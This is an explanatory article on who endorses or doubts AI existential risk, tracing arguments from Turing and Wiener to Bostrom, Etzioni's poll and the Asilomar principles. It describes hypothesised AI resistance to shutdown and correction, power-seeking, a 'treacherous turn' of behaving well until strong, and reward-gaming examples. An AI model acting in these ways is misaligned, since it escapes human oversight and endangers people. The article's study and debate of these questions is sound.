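# Who has endorsed concern about AI existential risk, and why some experts remain unconvinced

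## What the existential-risk claim says and what it means to endorse it

AI existential risk is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its own future. Some computer scientists have raised it publicly since the 1950s. Many famous scientists and company heads have joined them since 2014, while others with the same training and evidence have called the concern mistaken. Endorsers are people who have said publicly that the risk deserves serious attention, whatever probability they give it. Skeptics say publicly that the risk is negligible, too speculative to act on, or a distraction from more pressing problems, and a person can hold any one of these views without the other two.

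The three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, disagree about existential risk from AI. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the award for "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" in deep neural networks, the technology underneath today's AI systems, according to the citation reproduced in ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019). Hinton and Bengio have since come to endorse the concern, and Bengio was still warning of "huge dangers" in a November 2026 CBS News profile, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. LeCun rejects it, and is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned, according to Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). He told Forlini that he does not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

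Ignorance of the technology cannot explain why these three disagree, and different values are not an obvious explanation either. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) compares podcast interviews with LeCun and with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superhuman AI is impossible to control in the long run. Both men consider extinction unacceptable and describe the current technology in much the same way. They disagree about forecasts and about cause and effect, such as how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Each of these questions could be a crux, meaning that its answer would change a person's mind about the larger dispute. The comparison covers only the reasons the two men stated, which may differ from their actual reasons.

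### The argument in four steps

Endorsers state their argument in many ways. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses six premises. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) analyses a version with two: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Most versions fit into four steps.

1. AI systems may come to exceed human ability in the kinds of work that bring power.
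2. Their goals may not be the ones their developers intended.
3. Whatever those goals are, they will tend to give the systems reasons to resist correction and to gain resources.
4. If people and a more capable system come into conflict, the system may win, and the loss may be permanent.

Bengio summarized the claim when he told the Wall Street Journal that machines far smarter than people, with goals of self-preservation, would be a competitor to humanity. *Yoshua Bengio, parrain de l'IA, met en garde contre le risque d'extinction* reproduces his remarks in French.

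Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual field. Usage varies. For example, Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, defined AGI for survey participants as AI that does science and engineering research better than the best human scientists. Carlsmith's argument requires something narrower than superintelligence. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) quotes his criteria, under which the systems must outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that confer power today, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion. They must also plan with a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining power over people would bring them.

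Some skeptics object at this step, arguing that nobody will be able to build such systems or that they are too far off to plan for. In Field's survey of 111 AI experts, 42% agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", though the survey predates the systems of 2026.

The step about goals concerns alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) describes two ways alignment already fails on a small scale. First, developers often reward a stand-in for what they want because they cannot specify the real goal. One simulated agent was rewarded for seeing few unwatered tomatoes, and it put a bucket over its head. Second, training can teach a system a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere. One agent that had learned to open chests with keys was placed in a setting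 full of keys, where it collected the keys and ignored the chests.

Thorstad, a philosopher and a skeptic, accepts these examples but denies that they extend to an existential threat. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would also be misaligned, but it would threaten nobody. The argument requires an error so large that a system would be willing to disempower humanity to achieve its goal. Other skeptics deny that machines will have goals at all. In Field's survey, 37% agreed that future AIs will be "tools without their own goals or drives".

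The third step rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals lead an agent to the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. A system that schedules trains and a system that searches for a drug have nothing in common in their aims, yet neither can finish its work after somebody shuts it down. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement of the thesis in 2012, and Thorstad's main objection is that it runs together claims of very different strength:

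- Power would help an agent to achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would in fact be likely to pursue power.
- They would be likely to pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad compares power to money. Money helps with almost anything a person wants, yet few people would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. The existential-risk argument depends on the claim about permanent disempowerment, but evidence that power is useful supports only the first and weakest claim on the list. Endorsers can fairly answer that people hold back because of values that a badly misaligned system, by assumption, would lack. The argument then depends entirely on how severe misalignment will be.

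LeCun and the endorsers disagree most plainly about the fourth step, the outcome of a conflict. In Koçak and colleagues' reconstruction of his reasoning, LeCun expects progress to be gradual, countermeasures to follow each breakthrough, and new methods to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy replies that existential risk, unlike ordinary computer security, allows no second chance. Many specialists share a simpler form of LeCun's confidence. In Field's survey, 35% of respondents agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

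Some skeptics dispute only what follows from the four steps. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) formalizes one such argument, which is made by skeptics who call the concern a distraction. According to this argument, AI can threaten humanity only through human frailty, and there are good reasons to reduce that frailty anyway, so scenarios of machine takeover need few resources of their own. The paper treats the last inference as open to debate, and rightly, since measures against human failings in general might do little against a system that resists being switched off.

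Carlsmith states each premise on the condition that the earlier ones hold, so the probability of the conclusion is a product. For the four steps above:

P(catastrophe by this route) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × P(4, given 1 to 3)

Suppose one person gives each of the four steps a probability of 80% and another gives each 30%. The first person's combined probability is about 41% and the second's is about 0.8%, a fiftyfold difference, although neither regards any step as certain or impossible. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic helps explain how informed people can end up so far apart without any single dramatic disagreement. It also explains why a skeptic needs to reject only one step to reject the conclusion.

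### What an endorsement asserts

A person who endorses the concern may be asserting any of four things:

- The risk deserves research.
- It deserves priority beside pandemics and nuclear war.
- It has a particular probability.
- Developers should slow down or stop.

People can easily agree that the risk deserves research and still think it is overstated. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. The two figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements, which makes them endorsers on the first question but close to skeptics on the second.

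The standard text for the claim about priority is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation. Its signatories, including Hinton and Bengio, declared that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement does not include a probability, date or policy.

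P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Field contrasts Yampolskiy's 99% with LeCun's figure of effectively zero. Such numbers are hard to compare because people differ on the event and time span they mean, such as extinction within a decade or any permanent loss of control within a century. Some people also assume that AGI will arrive, while others include the chance that it never does.

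Two months before the extinction statement, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed a separate call for AI laboratories to pause for six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model (Goudarzi, 2023, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists). Bengio signed both texts. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the extinction statement while running companies that build the most advanced systems.

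Signing the extinction statement doesn't always mean believing that AI could cause human extinction. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, is still counted among the endorsers, but within days of signing he wrote in a blog post, *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He had read the statement as comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear weapons, "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". He didn't give a probability or call for a pause, and he concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements.

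Signatories may also have different catastrophes in mind. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, another signatory, distinguishes a decisive route from an accumulative one in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). The decisive route is the open takeover that the four steps describe. On the accumulative route, smaller AI-induced harms weaken economic and political structures until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. An endorser who fears the accumulative route need not accept instrumental convergence, and the product above does not include that route.

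### Who counts as an expert

The Center for AI Safety sorted its signatories into "AI Scientists", who include Hassabis and Amodei, and "Other Notable Figures", who include Altman, a US congressman, a climate scientist and a Harvard law professor. The organisation's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) described them all as a "historic coalition of AI experts" joined by philosophers, economists and scholars of pandemics and nuclear weapons. The signatories have very different expertise, so their endorsements should carry weight on different parts of the argument.

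People who build AI know how developers train current systems, what the systems can do and how they break. That knowledge bears most directly on whether machines will exceed human ability. It need not include the literature on why a capable machine might be dangerous. Every academic in Field's sample knew at least a little about machine-learning algorithms, but 70% had either never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard the term and knew nothing more. (Field's abstract gives a starker figure for the whole sample, that only 21% had heard of it. His own table contradicts this, since it leaves 37% who knew at least a little.)

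Safety researchers know the arguments about goals and control and the experiments that test them. Those in Field's sample were slightly less familiar than their colleagues with the mathematics of ordinary machine learning, and far more worried. Field takes the general link between familiarity and concern as a sign that skeptics need a better introduction to the ideas, but it could equally arise because worried people choose to read about safety and then work on it. His sample cannot be used to tell which explanation is right, because only about one in ten of the people he wrote to replied, and only roughly ten of the 111 respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship in Cambridge.

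Superforecasters are generalists whom researchers have identified by their unusually accurate record on short-term questions, such as whether a government will fall within the year. They are likely to know how often confident predictions fail and how to avoid giving a vivid story too much weight. Their record is weaker evidence of how well they can answer a question that has no close precedent and won't be settled for decades, and no forecaster has a track record on human extinction.

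Eminent scientists from other fields usually have no special knowledge of whether neural networks acquire dangerous goals. But scholars of nuclear weapons or epidemics are well placed to judge the 2023 statement's comparison of AI risk with nuclear war and pandemics, including how governments behave when a technology could kill millions. They are best read as saying that if the AI specialists are right about the machines, the danger belongs in the same class.

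Philosophers fit none of these groups, although Bostrom and Carlsmith wrote much of the argument and Thorstad wrote some of the most detailed criticism of it. They can check whether the conclusion follows from the premises, but it is mostly up to other people to judge whether the premises are true, and no single profession covers all of them. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Their deep understanding of how these networks learn helps them judge how capable the networks may become, but it doesn't give them a proven method for predicting whether people would notice a failure in time to correct it.

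## Early warnings and the field's replies, 1951 to 2017

Some of the founders of computer science were the first to warn publicly that machines might take over. One of the first specialists to rebut them in print had written one of the earliest programs that learned from experience.

### Turing, Wiener and Samuel

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer, raised the possibility of machines taking control in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester. He supposed that people had built machines able to learn. Such machines would never die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so he expected them to outstrip human beings before long. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he said. He referred his listeners to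 *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 novel about a country that has destroyed its machines for fear they would come to rule.

It's hard to tell how far Turing meant this as a warning. *Irony with a Point*, a scholarly article on the passage, notes that he had just been discussing intellectuals who would fear for their jobs, and he may have been teasing them. He was more sober in a BBC lecture of the same year, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, where he called the danger remote but "not astronomically remote" and said it could reasonably cause anxiety. In neither talk did he explain why the machines would want control or how they would get it.

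Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), explained how machines could cause harm. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and felt obliged to speak out about its dangers. His 1956 autobiography, quoted in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* (2017), describes his move from "the greatest secrecy" to "the greatest publicity". He gave his fullest warning in "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", published in *Science* in 1960.

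Wiener began by disputing a common reason for dismissing the danger, the belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. His counterexample was an IBM checkers program. It scored each possible move by weighting factors such as the number of pieces and their mobility. Between games it worked out from the record which weights would have separated the won games from the lost ones, then played on with those weights. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat its programmer. Wiener concluded that such machines were already beyond their makers' complete control.

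Wiener's argument required only that a machine be faster than people, not more intelligent. Such a machine could finish its task long before anyone understood what it was doing, so human criticism might come too late to matter. He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner could switch it off, but might go bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that he should have done so six months earlier.

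The other half of Wiener's argument concerned the purposes people give machines. He expected that soldiers would one day train learning machines on war games, because nobody can train them on real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice national survival. He compared this to folk tales about magic that grants wishes literally. People who start a fast and irrevocable process, he wrote, had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really desire. He also thought that intelligence and obedience conflict, as when a clever Greek slave ends up managing his Roman master.

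The article therefore contains early versions of two steps in the modern argument, the mistaken goal and the failure to correct it. Wiener never claims that a machine would protect itself from its operators, so the article lacks the idea of instrumental convergence.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program, replied in Science that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of his reply. Samuel argued that a machine has no will. Any intentions it seems to show are its programmer's, or are "subsidiary intentions" that follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer has specified. Apart from occasional malfunctions, a machine puts out only what someone has put in. In his view, anyone who thinks otherwise must believe in magic or think that human will is an illusion too.

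Samuel's reply does not address Wiener's argument, though it is a good answer to fears of a mechanical rebellion. Wiener had described a factory that follows its instructions exactly. Both men agreed that a machine's purposes come from people, and Wiener was worried because people state their purposes badly. Samuel also made a concession when he mentioned subsidiary intentions. If a machine can derive new aims from the ones its programmer gave it, some of those aims may be ones the programmer never considered and would not like. Later endorsers based instrumental convergence on such derivations.

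Samuel and Wiener disagreed mainly about foresight. Samuel counted every consequence of a programmer's rules as something the programmer had put in. Wiener thought it made little difference who wrote the rules if nobody could work out their consequences in time to act.

Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called the new field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In draft comments on an older Wiener paper about automatic machinery, Samuel (1981) admitted that computers had taken over work that Wiener thought was beyond them, especially storing and processing information. He supposed that Wiener would have been more frightened if he had foreseen this. But he still considered the fears "largely unjustified", and accused Wiener's followers of blaming the computer for human failings. Samuel presented the fears as a late obsession that had replaced an earlier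 good sense. However, Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes an essay that Wiener drafted for the New York Times in 1949, in which he already warned that machines would do what people asked of them and "not what we ought to ask them to do".

Other specialists also put the responsibility on the user. The news magazine that published *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with Wiener, quoted the computer scientist Robert Fano. He compared the computer to a knife, which is dangerous in irresponsible hands but which nobody would ban. Journalists often treated the worry as a new version of an old myth. In *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964), Gilbert Burck of Fortune grouped it with the stories of Frankenstein's monster and the sorcerer's apprentice. Wiener had also used the apprentice, but to illustrate how a command taken literally goes wrong.

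Freethink argues that Wiener's prophecies, like Butler's, failed to come true, and treats today's warnings as a repeat. The record is weaker evidence than Freethink suggests, because Wiener set no date for machines to become dominant and refused even to say when one would play master chess. His article does show that an eminent expert can warn of dangerous machines decades before there are any to switch off.

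### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added the idea that made the later argument so much more alarming than Wiener's. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it to a paper that Good wrote in 1959, but people usually quote the version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which appeared in 1965 in a volume dated 1966. The argument is short:

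1. Suppose that people build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of the cleverest human being.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
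5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make.

Gizmodo, in an extract from James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013), calls this "a simple and elegant proof". It proves less than that. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but a machine that can improve on its own design might still find each improvement harder than the last. Suppose that the first redesign adds 10 units of ability and every later one adds a fraction r of the gain before it. The total gain is then:

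10 + 10r + 10r² + … = 10 / (1 − r), if r is less than 1

If r is one half, the machines never gain more than 20 units in total, however many times they redesign themselves. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Good gave no reason to expect one value over the other, and much of the later dispute about how fast AI could improve itself is about the value of r.

Good also attached a condition to the fifth step. In the fuller text on Bookmate, an e-book site, the machine is the last necessary invention only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He did not say how to make it docile. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival "depends on the early construction" of such a machine. But Barrat reports that in a 1998 autobiographical note, written in the third person, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition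 would prevent people from stopping the machines.

Few AI researchers took up Good's argument over the next three decades, probably in part because the machines did not arrive. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* recalls that Marvin Minsky, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, said in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be mostly solved within a generation. Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, expected that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work a man could do. By 1982 Minsky was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on. These failed predictions gave later skeptics a good reason to distrust confident dates, but they have no bearing on what an ultraintelligent machine would do if somebody built one.

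### Joy's essay and the AAAI panel

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the subject back to a wide audience with *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in Wired in April 2000. He worried about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and large installations, which governments can watch. Joy thought the newer technologies would require little more than knowledge, and that their products might copy themselves, so a small group or a single accident could do unlimited harm. He expected computers powerful enough for human-level intelligence by about 2030. He proposed "relinquishment", meaning giving up research that was too dangerous.

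John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, two writers on technology and organisations, replied that Joy had considered how technology would advance but not how society would change in response. They argued that governments, courts, markets and scientists respond to a dangerous technology as it develops and so change its course. LeCun's confidence that countermeasures will follow each advance in AI rests on similar reasoning. This reasoning holds only if there is time to respond, which is why Joy put such weight on machines that reproduce themselves.

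Meanwhile, a small group outside the universities was developing the case about AI alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, and two colleagues founded the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) in 2000. The institute later rejected robot rebellion as science fiction. It said the danger was "indifference, not malice", because people need scarce resources to live and an AI might use those resources for something else. This answers Samuel's objection about the will, since a machine whose goal leaves people out could harm them without resenting them.

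A panel of leading researchers examined long-term AI futures in 2008 and 2009. It was convened by Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society in the United States. In the interim report of August 2009, the organisers described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. Some panelists wanted the society to tell the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explain why scientists were comfortable.

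The panelists nevertheless agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable for reducing unexpected outcomes. Some also wanted a better definition of an "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely one was. Most of them doubted the risk itself, but this position is close to endorsing the mildest form of the concern, which is that the risk deserves research. Their report gives few of the reasons for their skepticism, so it is more a record of expert opinion than an argument.

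### The endorsements of 2014 and 2015

By 2014, neural networks had begun to outperform older methods at recognizing images and speech, and large companies were acquiring the teams that built them. Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind that January. That summer, Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the first book-length treatment of the argument by an academic philosopher.

Bostrom brought together scattered ideas. He took the intelligence explosion from Good and added the thesis that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant system need not be wise or kind. He combined this thesis with instrumental convergence. He also described a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while it is weak because good behaviour serves its goals, and stops once it is strong enough to win. If that is possible, a long record of safe operation would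 not prove that a system is safe. Bostrom gave no firm date for superintelligence and did not assume it was near.

On 1 May 2014, the Independent published an article by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, was the only one of the four whose own field was AI. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". To show how little anyone was doing, they imagined a superior alien civilization announcing that it would arrive in a few decades, and humanity replying that it would leave the lights on. The article argued that the stakes were enormous and that only a few small institutes were working on the problem, but it did not estimate the probability of disaster.

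Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter in August 2014 and called AI potentially "more dangerous than nukes". At MIT that October, he guessed that AI was the biggest existential threat and compared developing it to "summoning the demon". Hawking told the BBC in December that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, also expressed concern in January 2015 while answering questions on Reddit. He expected that machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which could be good if people managed it well. A few decades later, he expected, their intelligence would be strong enough to worry about. He added that he did not "understand why some people are not concerned".

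Gates treated the concern as almost obvious and was puzzled that some people did not share it. He gave no argument that they had failed to answer, and many of them knew far more than he did about how the systems worked. By 2015 the list in Wikipedia's *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence* already included computer scientists such as Russell and Yampolskiy alongside physicists and entrepreneurs, whom critics soon pointed to.

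### The open letter of January 2015

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit that Tegmark had co-founded, gathered AI researchers and endorsers at a private meeting in Puerto Rico. Afterwards it released an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Hawking and Musk signed it, and so did Hinton, Bengio and LeCun.

The signatories stated that AI was progressing steadily, that its benefits could be huge, and that researchers should study how to reap them "while avoiding potential pitfalls". They called for more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." They didn't mention extinction, estimate a risk, or ask anyone to slow down. Most of the attached research agenda covers nearer-term problems such as employment, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous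 weapons and computer security. A shorter part discusses long-term control and quotes Horvitz on the possibility that people will one day lose control of superintelligent systems that would threaten humanity.

The letter is evidence that many leading researchers, including LeCun, would publicly support work on safety when nobody asked them to say that AI might kill everyone. It is weaker evidence that they were warning of doom, though news reports often presented it that way. Within days, Musk gave the institute 10 million dollars to fund safety research.

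### Ng, Brooks and LeCun reply

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, said in March 2015 that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He was arguing that the problem is too far off for anyone to work on usefully yet, and that it distracts from real problems that deserve attention, such as the loss of jobs.

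In Scientific American, Russell agreed that superintelligent machines were "probably decades" away, but thought people should use that time to plan. He called the safety problem feasible but not easy. Ng's comparison considers how far off the danger is but not how long the safety work will take, and whether an early start makes sense depends on both. Ng did have a point about usefulness, since engineers who try to design safeguards for a machine nobody can describe may waste their time. Some of what safety researchers wrote before 2015 assumed AI systems quite unlike the ones companies later built.

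Russell briefly answered three other dismissals in the same article. To the claim that people and machines can coexist by working in teams, he replied that a team needs shared goals, so the proposal assumes the problem is already solved. To the suggestion that people can switch a dangerous machine off, he replied that a superintelligent machine would have thought of that too. To those who said that superintelligence would never come, he recalled that Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of power from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, and that Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction the next day. The episode shows that experts can be wrong to say "never", but it is no reason to believe any particular forecast of a breakthrough. Experts can also err in the other direction, as Minsky and Simon did in their predictions.

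Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had directed MIT's AI laboratory, objected in a November 2014 essay that people were confusing progress in one part of AI with progress toward a mind. Systems had become much better at tasks such as labelling pictures, but they did not understand the world or have intentions of their own. He thought that, with great luck, the next thirty years might produce an AI with the intentionality of a lizard, and that a malevolent AI was nothing to worry about for a few hundred years. In 2017 he added that any superintelligence would develop gradually, and that the world would have changed and adapted by the time it arrived. He also complained that many endorsers of the concern credited future AI with unlimited powers, which made their claims as hard to refute as claims about magic, a word Samuel had also used in 1960.

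Russell had replied to a similar argument that November in *Of Myths and Moonshine*, a comment on the website Edge. He argued that a system could be dangerous without malevolence or consciousness if it competently pursued a badly chosen objective. A system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls will often push the others to extreme values if doing so improves the objective even slightly. For example, a delivery system told only to minimise journey time has no reason to limit noise, fuel use or risk to pedestrians. Russell compared the result to the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, as Wiener had.

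This argument answers the part of Brooks's case that depends on intentions. It doesn't answer his forecast that AI's power would grow slowly, which matters because a system with an incomplete objective is dangerous in proportion to its power. The pace of AI since then has made forecasts of centuries look less plausible, though in 2015 a careful person could easily have agreed with him about the machines of the day.

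LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, argued that people were projecting human drives onto machines. He said humans compete for resources, turn violent under threat and seek dominance because they evolved to do so. A machine would lack these tendencies unless somebody built them in, and he saw no reason why anyone would. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) lists a headline summarizing his position: "AI Won't Seek to Dominate Humanity Says Facebook's Head of AI". He also doubted the intelligence explosion. In 2015 he told the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, and that progress that looks exponential usually runs into some physical, economic or social limit.

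Endorsers could already answer LeCun's argument about drives with instrumental convergence, an early form of which the AI researcher Steve Omohundro had put forward in 2008. Russell's version was that a robot sent to fetch coffee can't fetch it if it is dead. This explains where the drives would come from without appealing to evolution. It doesn't show how strong they would be, so LeCun could still be right about any system whose goals are modest. His remark about curves is also sound, but it doesn't indicate whether progress would level off below human ability or far above it.

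### Alexander's list

In May 2015 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, published *AI Researchers on AI Risk* to challenge journalists who had begun to describe the dispute as one between worried outsiders and calm experts. He quoted about a dozen researchers who had taken the risk seriously, including Russell, Turing and Good. He also quoted Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who had called AI his number one risk for the century, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward. Sutton had warned that people who make superintelligent slaves will have superintelligent adversaries, a point close to Wiener's about Rome.

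The list refutes the claim that no real AI researcher was worried. It can't show how many were, because Alexander looked for worried ones. Some people on it were also relaxed about outcomes that would horrify others. Sutton, for example, expected ordinary humans to become less important and did not treat that as a catastrophe to prevent by any means necessary.

Alexander also argued that, on policy, skeptics and believers differed mainly in emphasis. As he read them, both camps thought that a few bright people should start on the early parts of the problem and that nobody should panic or ban AI research. The skeptics put more weight on avoiding panic and bans, and the believers on starting the research. That was a reasonable reading in 2015, when even LeCun had signed a letter calling for safety research and few endorsers asked for anything that would cost a company money. It fits Ng less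 well, because he thought that even the early work could wait. The agreement also depended on how little anyone was proposing, since people who disagree widely about a danger can both support a small research budget.

### The Etzioni poll

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to settle what the experts believed by asking a defined group of them. In March 2016 the AAAI sent a one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, members whom the society has honoured for lasting contributions to the field. Eighty replied, or 41%. The question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. The fellows chose among four answers:

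| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results that September in MIT Technology Review under the headline *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. He added the last two rows together and concluded that for 92.5% of respondents superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He also criticized the surveys that Bostrom had used, partly because they included people who were not AI experts, and quoted fellows who expected superintelligence to take centuries. The survey was anonymous, but some respondents, including Hinton, chose to give their names.

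Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell replied in the same magazine in November with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked about timing but drawn a conclusion about danger. A fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 and feared it would end civilization would have chosen the same answer, "more than 25 years", as one who expected it in 2500 and looked forward to it. Bostrom had never claimed that superintelligence was imminent, so showing that experts thought it was distant did not refute him. Dafoe and Russell added that one of the surveys Etzioni dismissed had asked leading researchers about outcomes, and that many of them gave a substantial chance of a bad one.

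The objection is correct. Etzioni could instead have added the second and third rows and reported that 75% of the fellows expected superintelligence to arrive eventually. The poll is good evidence for a narrower claim, that in 2016 hardly any senior AI researchers expected superintelligence within a decade and few expected it by 2041. It also identifies 20 clear skeptics, the fellows who answered "never". The views of the 54 who chose "more than 25 years" remain unknown, because they could have sided with either Ng or Russell on whether a danger that distant calls for action now.

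### The Asilomar principles

By then the concern had become respectable. In April 2016 the leading scientific journal Nature warned that machines could improve themselves "beyond our control", according to Wikipedia. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a second conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on limits to genetic engineering in 1975. More than a hundred researchers, executives and scholars attended, including LeCun and Bengio.

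The organisers had combined principles from earlier reports on AI and society into a draft. Attendees criticised the draft before the meeting, revised it in small groups and then voted on each item. The organisers kept a principle only if at least 90% of the attendees agreed with it, which left 23. Most concern research practice and familiar values such as privacy, transparency and shared prosperity. Five are about the long term. One is that systems that improve or copy themselves should be subject to strict safety and control measures. Self-improvement of this kind was the basis of the intelligence explosion that Good described and that the AAAI panel had doubted eight years earlier. Another is that people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, because there is no consensus.

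Agreement at that level is impressive for a group that included both camps, but the institute had chosen whom to invite, and a 90% rule favours wording that hardly anyone can object to. The principle on risk, for example, calls for planning and mitigation of catastrophic and existential risks "commensurate with their expected impact", or roughly the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. Someone who considered extinction fairly likely could read this as a call for an enormous effort, while someone who put the probability close enough to zero could sign it and expect to do almost nothing.

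## The "1 Percent Doctrine" argument for taking unlikely catastrophes seriously

The Asilomar wording doesn't specify how much effort a small chance of extinction deserves. The American writer Martin Ford had offered an answer in 2015, borrowing the "1 Percent Doctrine" from the war on terror. He argued that even people who think an AI catastrophe is very unlikely have good reason to take it seriously. This argument may appeal to skeptics because it seems to avoid the dispute over whether machines will have dangerous goals. But the doctrine's name covers two different rules. Under one, a danger is weighed by its probability, while under the other, the probability no longer matters once it reaches 1%.

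### Cheney's rule

In November 2001, the director of the CIA and a colleague briefed Vice President Dick Cheney about a meeting near Kandahar, Afghanistan. About a month before the September 11 attacks, Osama bin Laden and his deputy had met Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, who had held a senior post in Pakistan's atomic energy commission. Mahmood had helped found an Islamic organisation called UTN, which a Libyan informant told the CIA had once offered to help Libya build nuclear weapons. Nobody at the briefing knew whether Mahmood had made al-Qaeda the same offer.

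According to the journalist Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Cheney responded that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our ...". He added that the issue was the response, not the analysis. The wording rests on Suskind's reporting, and officials disputed other parts of his book.

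Cheney was separating what a government believes from what it does, not claiming that the analysts had underestimated the danger. This makes some sense, because a government that waits for proof of a nuclear plot may be too late to stop the attack. But his rule also ignores how likely the threat is and how much harm the response will do, both of which normally matter to a decision.

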